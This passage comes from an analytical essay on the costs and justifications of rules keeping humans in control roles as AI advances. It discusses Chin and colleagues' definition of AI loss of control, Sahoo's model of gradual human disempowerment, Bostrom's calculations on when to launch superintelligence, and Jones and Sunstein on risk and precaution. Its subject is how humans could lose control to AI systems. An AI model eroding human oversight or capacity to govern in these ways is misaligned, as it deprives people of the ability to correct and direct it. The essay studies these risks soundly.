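A common reply is that every government budget implicitly puts a price on self-government. If a legislature refuses to spend another $3 per person on checking election results by hand, it has judged that the extra protection is worth less than that. The trade-off exists even if no one states a figure, but it is harder to see.

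That is right about the extra protection, but it is little evidence of what elections themselves are worth. A household that turns down a second water filter has not put a low price on water. Likewise, the legislature's decision implies a price for making elections slightly safer, but not for having them at all. Budgets are also inconsistent. A government may pay $3 for one safeguard and refuse $1 for a better one, so an implied price shows only what officials did, and they may have been wrong.

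In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The sign of incommensurability is that slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice. Someone who can't rank a career as a lawyer against one as a musician probably still couldn't if the lawyer's salary rose by $100. If the careers were exactly equal in value, the extra $100 would decide the choice.

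Raz also thinks that some relationships partly consist in refusing certain exchanges. For example, a person who would sell a friendship for the right sum does not fully have a friend. He does not conclude that friendship is worth more than any amount of money, and people rightly take jobs that keep them away from their friends. Similarly, citizens might think that nobody who takes self-government seriously would sell a vote, yet decline to spend another $3 each on protecting self-government.

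Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who has defended cost-benefit analysis in government, accepts that some goods are incommensurable. In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (1994), he argues that measuring such goods on one scale can distort how people, on reflection, value them. But he denies that this makes the goods infinitely valuable or prevents people from choosing between them. He would have officials look at the different effects separately before deciding. In the invented control room example, they would look at the $10 million a year, the change in blackout risk, and any change in who can alter how the company runs the grid.

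Some of those choices would be easy even without a common scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in her introduction to *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Practical Reason* (1997), points out that people can often compare a great deal of one value with a trivial amount of another. If a rule cost half of a country's income and made its government very slightly more responsive, most people could reject it without putting a price on responsiveness. Where the cost and the gain are closer in importance, reasonable people might never agree, and a vote may be the best available way to decide.

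### Three kinds of priority, and which of them permits any cost

Whether the case for self-government justifies every cost, however high, depends on how much priority its defenders give it. If self-government has absolute priority, a society should always choose the option that protects it better and consider money only to break ties. A threshold view gives self-government priority until the cost becomes too high. If self-government only has heavy weight, enough money or other benefits can outweigh it.

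Suppose a set of mandates, paid for once, would lower the chance of permanently losing self-government by one percentage point. The threshold here is 10 per cent of a year's GDP. Under the heavy weight, self-government is worth three years' GDP, so a one-point reduction is worth 3 per cent of a year's GDP. Both figures are illustrative.

| View | Cost of 0.1% of GDP | Cost of 5% of GDP | Cost of 50% of GDP |
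|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Priority up to a threshold | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Heavy weight | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Suppose the mandates would lower the chance by only one in a million. Absolute priority still requires payment in every case. The threshold view still requires paying 5 per cent of GDP, which suggests that it also needs a rule about how likely the protection is to work. On the heavy-weight view, the United States should pay at most about $87 million (three years' GDP at $29 trillion a year, divided by a million).

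Absolute priority does permit any cost, so the critics are right about anyone who holds that view. It is hard to live by, because almost every law affects how well people can govern themselves, if only slightly, and so money would hardly ever count.

Some people set a different threshold, putting self-government first until a society has enough of it, after which people may trade it for other things. A society below that level would have to sacrifice any amount of other goods to reach it, so this view escapes the charge only for societies that already have enough. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) makes the priority depend on wealth instead. It ranks the basic liberties, including political ones, above economic gains, but only once a society is wealthy enough for people to exercise them.

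Even giving self-government absolute priority does not always favour a mandate. The mandate could reduce self-government overall if its cost left a country unable to fund its courts or dependent on a richer rival. A defender of absolute priority can ignore the money itself but still has to weigh these effects on self-government.

None of the four arguments against pricing self-government shows that it should have absolute priority. Three show that the figures may be biased, incomplete or unfit to settle the matter alone. The argument about standing comes closest, because a people that permanently gives up the power to decide cannot later correct the bargain. This is a strong reason to refuse such a bargain almost regardless of what is offered in return, but it is much less help in deciding how much to pay for a small reduction in the chance of one.

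### Does self-government need people in particular roles?

Self-government requires, almost by definition, that people fill a few roles themselves. If machines voted, sat in the legislature and served on juries, a people would not be governing itself, even if every law and verdict stayed the same. Because these roles are few, keeping people in them costs little compared with keeping people in every control room.

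For other roles, the answer depends on what control requires. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are attainable but not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. This definition emphasises what people manage to do over what they can make other things do. For example, a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. On this definition, humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. It could also lose control if AI caused enough disruption, even if no AI gained control.

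Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control: people must be able to set and change goals, they need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting, they need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system must have goals that fit together well enough. Control also comes in levels, and people can lose it at a lower level without losing it at a higher one.

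Chin and colleagues propose no test for human-role mandates, but their requirements suggest one for the control room. The public needs to be able to find out whether the grid is becoming less reliable or the software is favouring some districts over others. It also needs a legislature or regulator that can choose differently, and some way to make the company comply. Inspectors independent of the software's supplier could do this monitoring. A second supplier, or a simpler way to run the grid, could make it possible to change course. Dispatchers are necessary to collective agency only if nobody else could carry out the public's decision.

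They might also add less than they seem to, because control always belongs to particular people or organizations. If dispatchers take orders from the company, the company controls the grid, and the public gains only if it can direct the company.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people could keep the vote and formal authority but lose the ability to use them. It describes a future with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, in which systems that compete for attention keep governments busy with visible crises. Analysts who could have worked on slower dangers move to emergency work or leave, and human deliberation seems too slow. Governments delegate more to AI, and people get worse at the judgement they would need to object. The systems go on applying the values they started with,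 even if people's values have changed.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. When people have ways to contest decisions and long-term problems are guaranteed some attention, this still happens, but after 25 to 35 years. Sahoo argues that this is because contesting a decision takes the same expertise and standing that people are losing.

Sahoo therefore accepts deliberate inefficiency as necessary for keeping the capacity to govern at all. Bodies that work on prevention would have protected budgets even during a crisis, and barriers would limit how far economic power could buy political or cultural influence. Separate forums would let different regions and generations debate their values. People would also have to deliberate on high-impact public decisions, even if AI would decide better, because the ability to deliberate fades without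 use.

The timings deserve little confidence because they come from a model in which each kind of decline worsens the others, and nobody has measured how strong these effects are in a real government. Sahoo also makes preserving human agency the "primary constraint" on the design of government and names no loss large enough to override it. This gives agency nearly absolute priority, which invites the critics' charge. Sahoo offers a choice between perpetual inefficiency and eventual irrelevance, but leaves out arrangements that are inefficient in only a few places.

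However, Sahoo would reserve only major public decisions for people, not the 40,000 routine ones in the control room. Suppose a national government made 200 such major decisions a year and human deliberation cost $5 million per decision in delay and lost quality. The total would be $1 billion a year, or about $3 per American. Someone who placed a modest, finite value on self-government could still think that was worth paying, though the real cost could be much higher if some of the decisions were urgent.

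Sahoo's account overlaps with that of Chin and colleagues. If officials approved whatever an AI system recommended because they could no longer think of an alternative, they would have lost control on Chin and colleagues' definition too, since they would no longer be setting goals. On that definition, people would also have lost control if they knew only what the system told them and could not tell when it was failing. The two accounts still differ about practice. Sahoo thinks people must keep making hard decisions themselves to stay able to make them. Someone who relied on Chin and colleagues' definition could accept AI making most of those decisions, provided that people still chose the goals and could change them.

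Casner and colleagues' study of pilots gives Sahoo some support, since it found more errors of judgement than of handling. But governing is a different skill, and legislators have always relied on advisers who know more than they do. A government could test this by having officials work through some decisions before they see an AI recommendation, and by checking whether they can find serious faults in a recommendation that was deliberately made worse.

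Ordinary jobs might matter to collective agency in one more way. If governments serve people partly because they need people's work, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, it could be worth keeping many people in work of any kind, whether or not they decide anything important. A mandate does this badly. Striking dispatchers would have bargaining power only if the law also forbade the company to operate without them. That power would last only as long as the government was willing to enforce the law against the company, so it would depend on the public's control of its government and could not secure that control.

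## Bostrom's calculation of the cost of delay, and the charge that caution justifies any price

If AI would find cures sooner than people could, some patients will die while society keeps people in control and waits to be sure that AI is safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much danger would be worth accepting to avoid those deaths.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his early warnings about AI, asks when to launch superintelligence, rather than who may hold a job. By superintelligence he means AI far more capable than people. But he lists laws that make it harder to lay off workers among the policies that would probably slow AI down. A human-role mandate causes the loss he calculates only to the extent that it delays the cures.

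### The simplest model

Bostrom first compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, he assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

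(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. Even a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

The threshold is so high because the possible gain in life expectancy is so large. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 per cent (1 − 40 ÷ 60).

Bostrom also lets the quality of life differ before and after the launch. Even so, the number of years can outweigh almost anything else, including a loss of self-government. Suppose every successful launch left people with no say in how they were governed, and a year of such a life were worth a tenth of a year now. The 1,400 years would count as 140, and launching would still look worthwhile at any risk of extinction below 71 per cent.

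### Waiting for AI to become safer

Launching later might be safer. In Bostrom's second model, research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1 ÷ 40, or 2.5 per cent), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, and *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. His formula gives these waiting times:

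| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits come when the risk starts high and research moves at a moderate speed. If research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

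The death rate of 2.5 per cent overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The rate is this low because most people are still far from old age. With the actual death rate in the formula and a 5 per cent yearly fall in risk, the launch threshold drops from 32 per cent to about 12 per cent, so someone facing a 20 per cent risk today should wait. The threshold would rise again as people now alive grew older.

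Bostrom then adds three refinements. The next table applies his formulas to a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Best wait, years | Risk accepted at launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safety progress only | 8.8 | 32% |
| People discount future years by 3% a year | 15.3 | 23% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | 5.7 | 37% |
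| Extra years of life have diminishing value | 9.0 | 31% |

Discounting favours waiting because it shrinks the value of later centuries but leaves the danger of dying soon almost unchanged. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner, since waiting postpones it. The last refinement accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

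### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may go fastest once people can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore models a burst of rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then slower work. In many of his scenarios the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

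That pause keeps an option open. In one version of the model, the risk could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely. Developers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that it fails a test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. Developers can then launch early after passes and wait after failures, which a fixed launch date would not allow.

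This is quasi-option value, as in the example of the control room that waits for a winter's evidence. Bostrom adds the same condition, that decision-makers must be willing and able to act on the results. He and a defender of waiting can therefore agree that the option is valuable and disagree about when to accept the delay it requires.

Bostrom counts only people alive today, leaving future generations for later work, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He has doubts about pauses, partly because development could move to less careful countries, enforcement could require a powerful system of control, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

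### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*), Jones asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. His answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, a risk of about one in three is acceptable. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, well-being has an upper limit, and the acceptable risk is far lower.

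The table uses a risk aversion of 2, one of Jones's main cases, in which well-being has a limit. The middle column follows from his formula.

| What AI brings | Value of the future, in years of today's consumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| No AI | 325.0 | |
| Growth of 10% a year | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 350.0 | 7.1% |
| Growth of 10% and half the death rate | 458.0 | 29.0% |

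Infinite wealth adds little for people who are already well off, but living to 200 instead of 100 adds a great deal because it gives them more years to enjoy what they have. Jones says lower mortality is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since a death from cancer and a death caused by AI are equally bad for the individual. In SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, he calls the jump in acceptable risk a surprise.

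*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) supports the cautious half of this result. It finds that when risk aversion is above one, society should accept very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

The distinction matters for mandates, although Jones was not writing about them. A rule that slows medical progress gives up years of life, so its defenders need to show a larger benefit than if it only reduced output, which has diminishing value in a rich country.

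### Who counts, and who agreed to the operation?

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, not to Russian roulette. But surgical patients consent to the risk, and a launch would expose everyone to it. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks a launch should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also objects that Bostrom mostly counts well-being and ignores what people want. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström expects that most would find it absurd to accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life.

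He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey tactic", in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. This seems only partly fair, because Bostrom says in his subtitle that he is considering existing people and later repeats the restriction, although the surgery comparison is easy to quote without it.

Häggström recalls a different calculation, from 2013, that counted future generations. In it, Bostrom found that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives. At $10 million a life, a figure that was not part of Bostrom's argument, that would be $1 quadrillion, or about 34 years of American output. The two calculations support opposite conclusions largely because they count different people, and neither establishes who should be counted.

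Bostrom says in a footnote that readers can treat the probability of doom as the expected share of humanity that dies. This creates another problem, because on that reading a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone is no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would call the second plan monstrous, and the first might leave nobody alive. A defender could answer that deliberately killing people differs from allowing a dangerous technology. That may be right, but then comparing life expectancies is not enough to decide the matter. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in his model, which treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of extinction. He says people who see a difference might accept less risk.

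Bostrom's main results also assume that death rates stay as they are until superintelligence is launched. He accepts that an anti-ageing treatment developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, perhaps 50 years if it slowed age-related decline by 90 per cent, but he does not estimate how likely such a treatment is. If narrower AI tools could deliver it with doctors still in charge, people could gain many of the extra years without taking the larger risk of launching superintelligence.

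### Does delay save an option or waste lives?

Some opponents of delay go further than Bostrom and call delay a harm. If someone forcibly stops a surgeon from operating and the patient dies, the patient has been harmed, not just denied a benefit. By the same reasoning, a government that blocks a medical advance does something worse than a scientist who retires before making one. The analogy weakens if the blocked technology endangers other people, since a government may stop a surgeon whose operation could kill everyone in the hospital.

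Defenders of delay reply that waiting has option value, because AI may change society irreversibly and people are still learning about it. They would consider a ten-year delay worthwhile if the extra research raised the chance of a good future by two percentage points.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on whose interests count. At today's death rate, about 8 per cent of people now alive would die during those ten years. If a successful launch would have saved them, a two-point improvement in the odds would not make up for their deaths when only existing people are counted. It could be enough for someone who gives substantial weight to future generations.

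Opponents of delay also point out that every large change is partly irreversible, so the same reasoning would have recommended delaying the Industrial Revolution. This is a good objection to a general rule of postponing large changes, but a weaker one to quasi-option value, which depends on learning. A pause in 1780 would probably have taught people little about factories, whereas researchers can already test AI models for deception. The value of waiting depends on how much people would learn each year, and whether they could learn it just as well while using the technology.

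### Harm on both sides

Sunstein (2003) makes the general case against one-sided caution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. He considers a strong version of the principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this principle gives no direction, because regulation and inaction both create risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids both.

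A hospital group shows how this applies to human roles. Suppose diagnostic software would save 20 lives a year, but a mandate keeps the hospitals from using it. The mandate also keeps doctors in practice in case the software fails. The chance of a failure is 2 per cent a year, it would kill 500 people, and the doctors could save 60 per cent of them. On average they would save

0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 lives a year

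The mandate saves six lives a year by guarding against the failure but loses 20 through delay, a net loss of 14. A defender or critic who counts only one of these effects gets the wrong total. The mandate would save lives overall only if a failure would kill more than about 1,670 people.

All of those deaths are irreversible, so defenders cannot claim irreversibility for their side alone. But the policy of waiting can still be reversed. Hospitals that wait a year can still adopt the software, while hospitals that adopt it and lose their doctors may be unable to go back. The lives lost by waiting must be weighed against the value of keeping that choice open, and they may outweigh it.

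Sunstein thinks the strong principle appeals to people because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than they regret benefits they never received. They also tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect its probability, or to overlook the side effects of regulation. These habits could make losing a familiar human role seem worse than the deaths of patients whom better software would have saved. But the habits do not show that any particular mandate is mistaken.

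Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the precautionary principle. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down, and he allows that precaution can serve as "regulatory insurance". *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein 2005) recommends balancing costs against benefits instead of following the strong version. A defender of mandates can accept this recommendation and still support some mandates.

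### Where each defence stops

Critics say that the defences of human control would justify any price. Most of them have a limit, which the invented control room makes visible:

| Defence | What limits the price | Limit in the control-room example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost skill may not come back | The expected cost of rebuilding it, plus any harm in the meantime | $3 million, if rebuilding costs $15 million and the chance of needing it is 20% |
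| Option value | The expected loss that waiting avoids | $12 million for a one-year wait |
| Insurance | The expected loss prevented, plus an allowance for risk aversion | $11.25 million a year |
| Protection against catastrophe | The value of the lives at risk times the reduction in risk | Zero, if dispatchers make no difference to the risk |
| Absolute priority for collective agency | Nothing | None |

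Of the $12 million for option value, $8 million comes from the chance to learn, and that part is zero if the company would learn nothing by waiting.

Defenders should check these limits for overlap before adding them. The blackout that dispatchers insure against may be the same loss the company hopes to avoid by waiting, and adding the two would then count it twice.

Only giving agency absolute priority would remove any limit on the sacrifices caution can justify. A threshold, or a heavy but finite weight on agency, would restore one. Sunstein makes a similar point about the European Commission's statement that protecting health takes precedence over economic considerations. He replies that everything depends on degree, since a very slight improvement in health would not justify an enormous expense. Large expenses can also damage health, just as a costly mandate could weaken the institutions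 it was meant to protect.

### How the limits disappear in practice

An argument that limits how much to spend on caution can still justify spending it forever if people never revise their estimates. Suppose officials think the yearly chance that the control-room software fails is equally likely to be 3.8 per cent or 0.2 per cent, which averages 2 per cent. Ten companies then use it for ten years without a serious failure. That record would have a 2 per cent chance at the higher failure rate and an 82 per cent chance at the lower one. The officials should cut their estimate to about 0.3 per cent, which reduces the insurance value of the dispatchers from $11.25 million a year to $1.6 million. If they keep using 2 per cent, the $10 million mandate will pass every review.

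Years without incident are weaker evidence against a gradual loss of influence, so defenders who rely on that danger should say in advance what would reassure them. For instance, they might lower their estimate of the danger if officials could still find serious errors that testers had planted in an AI system's advice.

The limit also disappears if the loss is treated as infinite, because any reduction in its probability, however small, then justifies any sum. But a mandate might also raise the probability of the same loss, perhaps by leaving a country dependent on a more powerful rival. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so the calculation cannot rank them, which is a mathematical version of the paralysis Sunstein describes.

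Jones's model shows how much such reasoning can depend on a single assumption about whether AI lowers the death rate. When he gives future generations much more weight, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. It would approach zero if people stopped discounting the future altogether. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving future generations the same extra weight raises the acceptable risk from about 30 per cent to 91 per cent.

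A company that extends its wait each year can also end up waiting permanently. If the control-room company keeps waiting and gets no answer about its software, after twenty years it will have given up $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $12 million.

Bostrom describes two ways this could happen with superintelligence. People may set a launch date and lose their nerve when it arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Or the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer a few more decades of safety research, and each new generation of leaders may find its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad control over timing.

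Bostrom's own model has a mild version of the problem. When each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, a planner who faces the 50 per cent risk intends to launch after nine years. If she repeats the calculation in year nine, counting only the life still ahead, she will want to wait another 2.3 years, because the years just ahead of her are again the most valuable. The extra waits get shorter as the risk falls, but she would do better to decide at the start what evidence would be enough to launch.

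The case for speed can likewise justify almost any risk. In Bostrom's simplest model, the acceptable risk of killing everyone rises with the promised lifespan. It is 97 per cent for a promised 1,400 years and 99.996 per cent for a million years. If the promise is endless life, any risk short of certain death is acceptable.
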